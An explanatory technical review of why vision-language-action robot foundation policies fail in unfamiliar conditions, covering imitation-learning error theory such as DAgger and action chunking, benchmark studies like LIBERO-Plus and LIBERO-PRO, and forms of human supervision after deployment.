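# Why robot foundation policies fail in unfamiliar settings, and what human supervision after deployment does about it

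## Robot foundation policies, unfamiliar conditions and human supervisors

A robot foundation policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Engineers train it on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, so that one model can serve machines and jobs that would otherwise each need their own program. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further to produce robot actions. Google DeepMind introduced the approach in July 2023 with RT-2. By 2026 VLAs could fold laundry, make espresso and tidy kitchens, though not every time.

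In the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) distinguishes between a policy's capability, which is what it can do in a demonstration, and its reliability, which is how dependably it does the same thing in changing conditions after deployment. People often make up for the shortfall in reliability by watching the robot, taking over from it, correcting it or answering its requests for help.

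### From camera image to movement

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. When someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, the model receives that instruction, images from up to four cameras (front, back and one on each wrist) and the robot's configuration, such as its joint angles and torso height. It first produces a short text that names the next step, such as "pick up the cup". From that text and the current images, it then produces 18 or 19 numbers at a time, 50 times a second, which set target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a target speed for the wheels. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, and no separate program plans a path or checks for collisions. Once the gripper holds the cup, the model names the next step. One attempt at a task,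 from the start to success, failure or time-out, is called a rollout.

In the notation of Black and colleagues, the model splits the job into two factors:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}, \hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \hat{\ell}) \; \pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ stands for the images and the robot's configuration at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction, $\hat{\ell}$ for the text of the next step and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the coming actions. The original instruction affects the movement only through $\hat{\ell}$. A robot of this design can therefore fail by picking the wrong step, even if it carries that step out well, or by missing the cup after picking the right step.

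The coming actions form an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the policy predicts at once and executes before it acts on new images. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later model from the same company, uses chunks of 50 steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before a new prediction replaces the rest. At 50 steps a second, that takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If the cup slips just after a chunk begins, the robot goes on for that long as if it still held the cup.

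The policy learns these abilities mostly by imitation. Human operators steer robots through tasks by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the model to make the operators' actions as probable as possible given the images and the instruction. This first stage, called pre-training, uses very broad data. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For π0.5, Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the pre-training examples came from other sources, such as fixed arms, laboratory recordings and captioned pictures from the web.

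The next stage is post-training, which is further training for a particular robot, site or task. For π0.5, Physical Intelligence narrowed the data to household work and kept only successful robot episodes below a set length. Since October 2026, the company has let outside users do this stage themselves by uploading data and fine-tuning its latest models, which they can then run on their own robots.

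Policies trained by imitation are known to suffer from compounding error. Demonstrations mostly cover the situations that skilled operators get into, so a policy's small mistakes can carry the robot into situations it has rarely seen, where it makes larger mistakes.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A situation is out of distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which the policy was trained. The term is vague unless we also specify how the situation differs. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) identify 22 kinds of single change to a base task, based on whether the change affects the images, the wording of the instruction, or the movement an expert would make. The table below groups these into broader categories and applies them to the cup.

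| What has changed | Example | Does the right movement change? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The sink is steel instead of white, or the light is dim | No |
| Camera position | Someone has knocked the front camera askew | No |
| Layout | The counter is higher, or a pan blocks the way | Yes |
| Object | A wine glass stands in place of the mug | Yes |
| Instruction | "Put the thing I drank from in the sink" | No, if the cup is still the target |
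| Robot body | The arm is longer, or the gripper is of another type | Yes |
| Task | The robot must rinse the cup as well | Yes |

The last column shows roughly what each change requires of the policy. In dim light, the policy only has to ignore a difference in the image. With a new gripper, it may have to produce movements that no operator ever recorded. A new camera position is an awkward case because the arm should move exactly as before, even though every point in the image now corresponds to a different place in the room.

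A test can be familiar in some ways and new in others. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested two VLAs that had been fine-tuned on 40 simulated tasks. The 90 test tasks were outside that set and combined new instructions with familiar scenes.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. No rollout repeats a demonstration exactly, if only because the cup is in a slightly different place, so how novel a situation is depends on how many recorded examples resemble it and how closely. Black and colleagues, for instance, separated new objects of familiar categories from objects of categories absent from the training data. As the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104, performance improved on both, but faster on the familiar categories.

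*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) gives a precise formal definition of "out of distribution". It treats a task as a sequence of subtasks and counts any valid combination missing from the training data as out of distribution, even if every part of that combination is familiar.

ar. A policy might have put cups in sinks and plates in racks, for example, but never a cup in a rack. The definition works as long as someone can list what the training data contain.

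With a large model, nobody can be certain which tasks are unseen. Ai and colleagues concede this about their own test tasks, because related skills may appear elsewhere in the data under another label or as an incidental part of another task. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), gives an example. The model could partly load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the team had collected no data for that task. After a long search, the team found two of its own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings in an open-source dataset. It suspects that web images and text also contributed. "Unseen" therefore tends to mean that the developers did not deliberately collect data for the task.

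Ai and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in practice, because users want such a model to recombine familiar parts anyway. That seems right for someone who wants to know whether the robot can do a job, but it is less reassuring when deciding which jobs need a supervisor, because the person deciding cannot look up how similar a new kitchen is to the old ones.

### Novelty is not failure

Robot foundation policies sometimes fail at familiar tasks and often succeed at new ones. A single model, π0.5, has both succeeded and failed at each kind of task. Three of the examples below come from simulations by Kwon and colleagues, and the household example comes from Black and colleagues.

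| | Succeeds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, a task from the fine-tuning set: 41 of 50 rollouts | The same task: the other 9 rollouts |
| **Novel** | Putting dishes in the sink in real homes absent from the training data | Putting a black bowl in the top drawer, an instruction outside the fine-tuning set: the robot gets stuck at the drawer until time runs out |

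Unfamiliar conditions make failure more likely, sometimes much more likely. In those simulations, π0.5 succeeded in 93.1% of familiar rollouts (139 failures in 2,000) and 27.1% of rollouts with unfamiliar instructions (328 failures in 450). The drop is smaller for π0.7 on real robots. According to Ai and colleagues, its success rate is often above 90% on seen tasks and is 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot.

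A low out-of-distribution score on its own does not separate the difficulty of the task from the effect of the unfamiliar conditions. *RoboGene* (2026) reports real-robot tests with new objects, backgrounds, distractors, lighting and instructions, in which three policies averaged between 15.8% and 19.0% over 1,500 trials each. Scores varied widely by task, from 2% at building with blocks to 46% at grilling skewers.

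The failures a supervisor sees depend on how often each kind of situation comes up. At the two failure rates that Kwon and colleagues measured, unfamiliar instructions would have to make up about 9% of a robot's work before they caused more failures than familiar ones. Below that share, a novelty detector, which warns only of unfamiliar situations, would miss most failures. It would also raise false alarms in the roughly a quarter of unfamiliar rollouts that would succeed. A failure predictor instead estimates whether the current rollout will fail, though it may use similar signals.

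### What a supervisor can do

The most basic form of supervision is watching the robot. This takes attention even when nothing goes wrong, and the person may still react too late. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that a robot may have carried out part of a bad action chunk before the operator can see its consequences. It proposes overlaying a preview of the planned motion on the real workspace so that the operator can step in earlier.

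A person who steps in usually steers the robot by remote control for a while and then hands it back. Any such action during a rollout is an intervention, and the person's movements become a correction if someone keeps them as training data. Corrections are not always good. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real human interventions and found them suboptimal and somewhat at odds with what the policy was learning to do. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality, because these robots are hard to steer.

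In a help request, the robot itself stops or pauses and calls on a person, who need not have been watching. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, proposes that each robot should have a "site envelope", the limits of space, workflow and model competence within which its actions remain valid. Outside these limits, the robot should restrict itself, hand over to a human or move to a safe state. Relying on the robot to call for help saves human attention only if it can detect that it has crossed the limits, a task that a takeover leaves to the person.

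With verbal guidance, the policy still controls the robot's motors. Ai and colleagues coached π0.7 through new kitchen tasks with step-by-step commands such as "open the air fryer". Kwon and colleagues used a narrower method, in which a person watches a failed rollout and writes one sentence about what to change, and a language model converts that sentence into a brief push added to the policy's actions. After they had moved the base of a real robot arm, one sentence per failing run, written in 40 to 80 seconds, raised successes at picking and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two conditions. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials, with and without the added sentence.

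Finally, a person can label outcomes afterwards. Amin and colleagues have people label each episode as a success or a failure, then use these labels to train a second model to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. Ai and colleagues use finer labels, with a quality score from 1 to 5 and a flag on segments that contain a mistake.

### Rescuing a rollout and improving the model

These forms of supervision can rescue the current task and improve the next version of the model so that fewer tasks need rescuing. Labels written after the event can only improve the model, while a takeover that nobody records helps only with the current task.

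The one-sentence corrections of Kwon and colleagues are similar to rescues. They can be reused on later attempts at the same task, but the model does not learn from them, and a new task or a new change in the setting needs a new sentence. They can also make successful attempts fail. When the researchers applied the microwave correction to all 50 rollouts instead of only the failed ones, it recovered 5 of the 9 failures but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes. An intervention has to be judged by both numbers, and a person who steps in only after failures never sees how many successes it would spoil.

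Other methods aim at both purposes. After Ai and colleagues trained a higher-level policy on their coaching commands, the robot performed the coached tasks about as well without a coach as with one. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) combines takeover with language. A program adds up the distance and direction of each physical correction, translates the result into a verbal command, and stores the correction and command together for training.

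A human takeover that rescues the robot does not necessarily provide good training data. Amin and colleagues train on expert corrections but doubt that corrections alone can fix everything. Taking over disrupts the rollout, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and a correction does little for subtler properties such as overall speed. Taking over early may prevent damage, but it also leaves unknown whether the policy would have recovered by itself.

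### Three questions

Three kinds of evidence help explain why robot foundation policies still fail. Theory can show how small errors grow, and controlled tests, often in simulation, can isolate the effect of a single change. Tests on real robots are closer to deployment conditions, but they usually involve fewer trials and several changes at once.

Training experiments give the most direct evidence about which kinds of supervision fix which failures, because they can compare models that learned from different kinds of human input. Reports on deployed robots add information that laboratory studies tend to leave out. Ando warns that a robot can look autonomous while depending on an engineer who repeatedly restarts it or an operator who rewrites its prompts, and that benchmark scores do not reflect this labour.

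A robot's request for help is worth making only if a person can do something useful in time and asking is less of a burden than the failure would be. That condition can be stated exactly in theory, but predicting a failure is not enough to establish that it holds. Researchers can test failure predictors on recorded runs to see whether a warning would have come before the failure, but only live trials can show how a person would respond to it.

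## Theory: how small errors grow and what corrections change

Errors compound because a policy's actions determine which situations it encounters next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

### The quadratic bound

Take a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a rollout under the policy $\pi$, and $J(\pi^*)$ the expected total cost under the expert. Suppose that, averaged over the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

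$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

As long as the policy has agreed with the expert at every step, it is in a state that the expert could have reached, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ applies. The chance of a first mistake in $T$ steps is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$. After that mistake, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where the worst case is an extra cost of 1 at every step. At most $T$ steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most $T \cdot T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$.

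With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 300$, which is six seconds of movement at 50 actions a second, the bound is 90, equivalent to 90 completely bad steps out of 300. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, we would expect only 0.3 mistakes.

If each step carried the same independent risk of a mistake, a robot that never recovered from its first one would spend an average of about 41 steps in trouble. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem, due to Kääriäinen, in which one wrong output disrupts later outputs. Their formula for it gives about 37 mistakes at these values. The bound is therefore roughly double the result in these cases, but the quadratic growth it describes does occur.

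The bound is still a worst case, and many robots will stay far below 90 because one poor command lasting a fiftieth of a second often has no lasting effect. Halving the error rate halves the bound, and doubling the length of the task quadruples it. Total cost cannot exceed $T$, so once $T$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, the theorem allows anything from perfect work to total failure. Here that happens at 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and most household tasks take longer.

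### Labels on the policy's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting expert labels in the states that the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is a loop:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and training fits a first policy to the demonstrations.
2. The robot attempts the task under that policy while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each recorded state with the action they would have taken there.
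4. Training fits a new policy to all the data so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps so that the robot spends less time in states a better policy would never reach. At the end, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The bound for a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ on its own states is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

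where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls every step after it. The proof starts from a rollout that the expert controls throughout. Now give the policy the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all $T$. Each change hands over a single action. On average the policy differs from the expert in that action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the difference costs at most $u$. Adding up $T$ such changes gives $uT\varepsilon$.

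If recovery from one mistake adds at most $u = 5$ to the total loss, the bound in the example is 1.5 instead of 90. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states in the quadratic bound but on the policy's own states in the linear bound, and those may be harder to handle. If the error rate on the policy's own states were 0.01, the linear bound would be 15.

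DAgger guarantees that one of its policies does nearly as well on the states it visits as the best single policy would do on all the states collected. This requires a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this by assuming a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks do not have. The guarantee also requires on the order of $uT$ rounds, or 1,500 in the example before constants and logarithms, with unlimited rollouts in each round. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore cautions that the improved bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

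In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, adding about one lap of data per round. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. A controller trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because those laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In a Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained on those demonstrations often got stuck right up against one.

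The size of $u$ depends on the task. If a cup slips by a centimetre, an expert can grasp it again within a few steps. If the cup breaks, nobody can recover, and $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the linear bound quadratic again. Labels on the policy's own states therefore help most where an expert can still undo a mistake.

DAgger also differs from the takeovers that supervisors usually perform. In the simplest form of DAgger, the policy stays in control and an expert labels every state the policy reaches. A supervisor who takes over supplies actions only for the states after the takeover, many of which the policy would never have reached by itself. A supervisor who always steps in early may leave the worst states unlabelled. *Physical AI* notes that training on corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

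### When the length of the task stops mattering

Part of the quadratic growth comes from adding up costs over every step. A longer rollout has more chances of a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong afterwards. If the only cost is failure of the whole task, counted as 1, the number of steps left after the mistake no longer matters. With a mistake probability of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at each of 300 steps, about 26% of rollouts contain at least one mistake, so the success rate is at most 26 percentage points below the expert's.

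*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a stronger result from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. If a policy reproduces the expert's entire sequence of actions in 99% of rollouts, its success rate can be at most one percentage point lower than the expert's, whether a rollout has 30 steps or 3,000. Foster and colleagues show that training with the log-loss, the usual objective for language models, can directly limit the difference between whole trajectories. Under their conditions, ordinary imitation need not get worse as rollouts get longer.

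Those conditions include a total reward that stays on a fixed scale as the task gets longer. Training must also bring the policy's distribution over trajectories close to the expert's in Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A longer task can still be harder if it contains more to learn, but length alone does not make it harder.

### Continuous actions

The results so far count a mistake whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's. That works for words or button presses, but a robot's target position is a real number, and a policy that outputs 0.4127 where the expert would have chosen 0.4126 has made a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function of bounded slope on an interval. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function, but if any difference counts as a mistake, its expected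 error rate is still 1. The quadratic bound is then uninformative, because $\varepsilon = 1$.

They therefore measure how far apart the actions are, and find that errors can grow exponentially even in problems that look easy. In their main theorem, the expert is deterministic and its actions vary smoothly with the state. The system is also stable, meaning that the effect of a push fades exponentially whether or not the expert reacts to it. The learner has $n$ demonstrations but does not know the dynamics (how the system responds to actions). It must return a "simple" policy, which depends only on the current state, varies smoothly with it, and adds either no random noise or noise of a fixed kind.

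For any such learner, some problem of this type exists in which the expected extra cost is at least

$$C \min\{1.05^T \varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is an error a good learner can achieve on the expert's states, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy may vary. The first term grows tenfold about every 47 steps until it reaches the cap.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows what goes wrong. Let $x_t$ be the robot's drift from the demonstrated path and $u_t$ its corrective action (not the recovery cost $u$ above), with

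$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho x_t + u_t.$$

Here $\rho > 1$, and $\xi$ is $+1$ or $-1$. An expert who knows the sign can cancel the drift at once. The demonstrations contain no drift, so the learner cannot infer the sign from them. Close to the path, any smooth policy behaves roughly like $u_t = kx_t$. Each step then multiplies the drift by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign, and no choice of $k$ makes both less than 1 in absolute value.

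This toy system would drift even without control. The full proof uses pairs of two-dimensional systems that settle down on their own, so errors grow only because the policy responds to them in the wrong way. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the construction, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the drift in rollouts rose. In one comparison, random actions did better over time than all the learned policies because the system damped each random push. A low error on recorded demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a policy can recover.

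If the system is not stable by itself, the lower bound becomes $C\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n, 1\}$ for every learner that sees only expert demonstrations, even one that uses memory or randomness. The theorem requires at least 52 state variables for a 300-step task. Like the main theorem, it shows that hard problems exist, but not how common they are in kitchens or factories.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation has an error bound that grows only linearly with $T$ if the expert's states are spread out with a sufficiently smooth probability density. In effect, the demonstrations must contain the nearby states into which a slightly wrong policy would drift. The bound also requires that the expert can stabilise the system, that both policies are smooth, and that the error on the expert's states is already small.

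### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Robot engineers already use two methods that can prevent errors from growing exponentially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) works out when each method does this.

The simpler method is to execute actions in chunks. While a chunk is running, the policy cannot react wrongly to its own drift, and a stable system has time to damp the drift. The theorem requires a system that is stable without feedback and policies whose actions do not change too sharply with the state. The chunks must also match those of a policy that would be stable in some model of the dynamics, even an inaccurate one. If the chunks are long enough, the squared error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task.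 The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants.

Predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action does not give this guarantee. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that the number of actions the robot executed before looking again mattered more than the number it predicted.

Their stability condition suits robot arms fairly well, because the controllers that drive an arm towards the policy's target positions also pull it back after a disturbance. But no controller pulls back an object the arm is handling, such as a cup that has started to tip over. In a simulated running robot without position controllers, executing chunks made performance much worse.

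Zhang and colleagues analyse noisy demonstrations for systems that are not stable by themselves. A computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands before the robot executes them, but records the commands the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. Half the demonstrations have no added noise, so that the policy also learns the normal path. The squared trajectory error is at most of order $T$ times the error on the mixed data if the dynamics and both policies are smooth, the expert can stabilise the system and the noise is not too large.

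This method needs only one round of data collection, before the policy has controlled the robot. In simulated locomotion, it performed about as well as DAgger and a related iterative method. People can therefore teach some recoveries without waiting for a deployed robot to fail. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much additional rounds of interaction would help, and they warn that random disturbances may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

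Later experiments cast doubt on stability as the main reason chunks help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) compared chunked policies with delayed ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the delayed policies did as well as the chunked ones or better. π0.5, fine-tuned on the same family of tasks, also worked as well with a delay as with chunks.

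One reason seems to be that human operators respond to what they saw a moment ago. Lazzati and colleagues could predict an operator's action best from the observation ten steps earlier. They agree that chunks reduce compounding error, but find that acting on a delayed observation often does so too. Where a delay doesn't match the benefit of chunks, they attribute the difference to an effect like that of averaging several models, because a chunked policy learns to predict the same action from observations of different ages. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) also examines operators' dependence on the past, and notes that robots trained by reinforcement learning, or controlled by a planner, usually do best when they replan as fast as possible.

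*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports how action errors develop during a rollout, both within a chunk and with replanning. Few states were clearly stable, and errors often grew where the measurements could determine whether they were growing or shrinking. The stability condition behind the chunking theorem thus seems to fail in many individual states, which fits the finding that chunks also help for other reasons. The paper also concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly, with deliberate disturbances, because standard imitation does not reliably produce it.

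### What carries over to foundation policies

Pre-training can improve two of the quantities in these theorems. More data and a larger model can lower $\varepsilon$ on familiar tasks. Recordings from many operators, robots and rooms also cover more of the states around any one path, which brings the data closer to the spread-out distribution in the positive result of Simchowitz and colleagues. The match is loose because their theorem concerns the states of one task and its density condition is hard to check on camera images. Pre-training does not change $u$, because the difficulty of recovering from a mistake, such as breaking a cup, does not depend on which policy made it.

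The theorems are much less useful for a new object or task. They compare the policy with an expert on a problem for which expert data exist, and they assume the same dynamics and distribution of starting states in training and use. A policy that has only handled mugs may choose the wrong grasp for a wine glass at the first step, with the arm in the right place and before any small error has had time to grow. The low $\varepsilon$ measured on mugs does not limit the error on wine glasses. If the policy disagreed with an expert at half of its steps, even the linear bound would be 750 for a 300-step task, which would not rule out any outcome.

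Robot foundation policies can thus fail for two separate reasons. One is compounding error, where the policy acts well in the states that the demonstrations cover but drifts out of them. The other is missing expert data, where the training data doesn't determine the right action, even at the start. The two failures can look the same. For example, a robot stuck at a drawer may have drifted into an awkward position, or it may never have learned what the instruction requires there.

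A supervisor can get some indication of whether drift or missing data caused a failure by putting the robot back on a good path partway through the task. If it then finishes, drift was probably the cause. If it fails again from several good positions, missing data is more likely. The two can also combine, for instance when dim light makes every action slightly worse and the robot drifts sooner.

When errors compound, a correction shows the policy how to return to a task it can already do, and the DAgger bound describes what such labels can achieve. If expert data are missing, the correction is one of the first demonstrations of the new task. DAgger can still improve the policy on wine glasses once an expert labels enough attempts with them, but its bound does not extend to the next unfamiliar object. These theorems do not cover how the network generalises, so only tests can measure whether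 learning about wine glasses also helps with jugs.

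## Controlled tests that change one condition at a time

To find out what makes a policy fail, researchers can take tasks it already solves, change one thing and measure how far its success rate falls. Many of these tests start from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Developers usually fine-tune a VLA on LIBERO's demonstrations and then report its success on the same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test versions differ from the training versions only by tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions. A policy could therefore score above 95% by memorising the tasks.

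### Seven changes to familiar tasks

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to LIBERO tasks and tested ten models. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,030 tasks in the resulting benchmark. The table gives success rates for two of the ten models, OpenVLA-OFT (a version of the open-source VLA OpenVLA) and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5). The last column gives the average fall in success across all ten.

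| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
| Camera position or field of view | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 |

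A new starting pose puts the arm off the demonstrated path from the first step, much as compounding errors do later in a rollout. Models that fail when the starting pose changes would probably also struggle to recover from their own errors.

Moving the outside camera does much more damage when the robot has no second camera on its wrist. The success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist view fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when the camera moved. A wrist camera travels with the gripper, so its close-up of the object stays the same when the other camera moves. It also helps in poor light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the outside camera, three models that had coped well with lighting changes still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

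Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the changes and 96.2% with new starting poses. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult. Its strongest competitor, π0.5, scores 2.1 points lower overall.

Published scores for the same model can differ widely. For π0.5, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% overall and 86.7% with noisy images, while *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.0% and 53.2%. Details of fine-tuning and evaluation can evidently matter as much as the choice of model, so comparing scores within one study is safer than comparing them between studies.

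### Memorised positions

Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into two kinds. Adding extra objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, while moving the target caused large drops in performance.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 rollouts per task and found the same weakness. All three exceeded 90% success on standard LIBERO, but success fell close to zero in most tests that moved the objects or slightly altered the task. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded in 38% of rollouts on one group of tasks with moved objects. OpenVLA and π0 reached zero success once an object was about 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4.

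These falls are too large to be due to chance. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), which follows LIBERO-PRO's official protocol, uses only 20 rollouts per task, or 200 for each group of ten tasks under each type of change. Even with 200 rollouts, sampling error is at most about 7 percentage points either way.

The individual rollouts suggest that the policies had memorised movements. When the target was moved, the arm reached for its old position. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed, the arm closed its gripper on empty air, and when a can of alphabet soup replaced the bottle, it picked up the soup. One model could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

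### Instructions that make no difference

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm in the table above, possibly because the models make little use of it. Fei and colleagues tested this by deleting the instruction. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one, and it got markedly worse only on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the robot still tended to fetch the original object.

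*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests more models with instructions that conflict with the task they learned for a scene. All of them showed the problem, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 0.4% of rollouts. The paper also proposes a partial remedy, which estimates what the policy would do from the images alone and amplifies the difference the instruction makes. With this correction, π0.5 completed the learned task less often but still succeeded in only 10.3% of rollouts on the hardest set of instructions.

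A policy has little need for the instruction if the scene already identifies the task. In one part of LIBERO, ten tasks share a single scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) tested OpenVLA on these tasks in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, and it succeeded in 78% of 352 rollouts. It must have been using the instruction, at least to identify the task.

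When Srivastava and Aqlan told the robot to avoid a task, for example with "do not put the bowl on the stove", it carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts and completed no task in the other 25. A simple classifier could detect the "not" in the model's internal activations, but the word had little effect on which goal the model represented. None of the ten instructions used for fine-tuning contained a negation, so different training might change the result. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction.

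They also changed the instruction partway through 285 rollouts, as a supervisor might when the robot is about to do the wrong thing. The robot followed the new instruction in 35% of them. It always switched for some pairs of tasks and never for others, and it switched less often when the change came later. Whether verbal correction works therefore depends on the policy as well as the supervisor. Ai and colleagues could coach π0.7 through new kitchen tasks, but OpenVLA would often have failed to follow such coaching.

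### How training data teach shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes such failures to how large robot datasets are assembled. They combine many smaller collections that have little variety within them and differ greatly from one another, so features irrelevant to a task can still predict it. An experiment that made the data less fragmented supported this explanation.

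Suppose one laboratory records only cups, always with the camera on the left, and another records only drawers, always with the camera on the right. A policy can tell from the viewpoint whether to grasp a cup or pull a handle. Adding a few recordings of cups from the right may not be enough. If 95% of the data still follow the old pattern, a policy that uses only the viewpoint will choose the correct task 95% of the time. More recordings that follow the old pattern would not help either, because the policy needs examples in which the viewpoint and the task vary independently.

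Xiao and colleagues tested whether targeted data could repair such weaknesses. They took simulated scenarios in which all 12 of their models had failed, set some aside for testing, and created variations of the rest with objects in new positions, reworded instructions or new combinations of steps. After fine-tuning on about 5,200 successful demonstrations of these scenarios, π0.5 improved by 72.4 percentage points on the held-out ones. Only six scenarios were held out, and they came from the same families of tasks, so the result shows that fine-tuning can repair known weaknesses but is little evidence that it would repair undiscovered ones.

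### Two-armed robots and mobile robots

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) extended controlled tests to 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms. It compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller imitation policy without pre-training. Each model learned from 100 demonstrations per task, and each task was then run 200 times under each change.

Neither model was good at the unchanged tasks. ACT succeeded in 29.2% of one-armed and 44.5% of two-armed rollouts, while π0.5 succeeded in 21.2% and 12.6%, respectively. Morgan and colleagues therefore averaged the effects of the changes only over tasks with at least 10% success before any change. Visual changes reduced ACT's success by about 29% on average and π0.5's by 8% to 10%. They attribute π0.5's smaller drop to its larger vision model and its pre-training on web images.

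Changing the instruction had the opposite effect. ACT did almost equally well with a paraphrase, random words or no instruction, so it was probably ignoring the text. The two-armed π0.5 lost 63.6% of its success with a paraphrase and 91.2% with random words. It lost 87.8% with an instruction for another task, but part of that loss may be a good sign, since a policy that followed the new instruction would fail the original task. A policy whose success drops only slightly after a change of wording may therefore have understood the instruction or ignored it, and researchers need to test an instruction with a different meaning to find out which.

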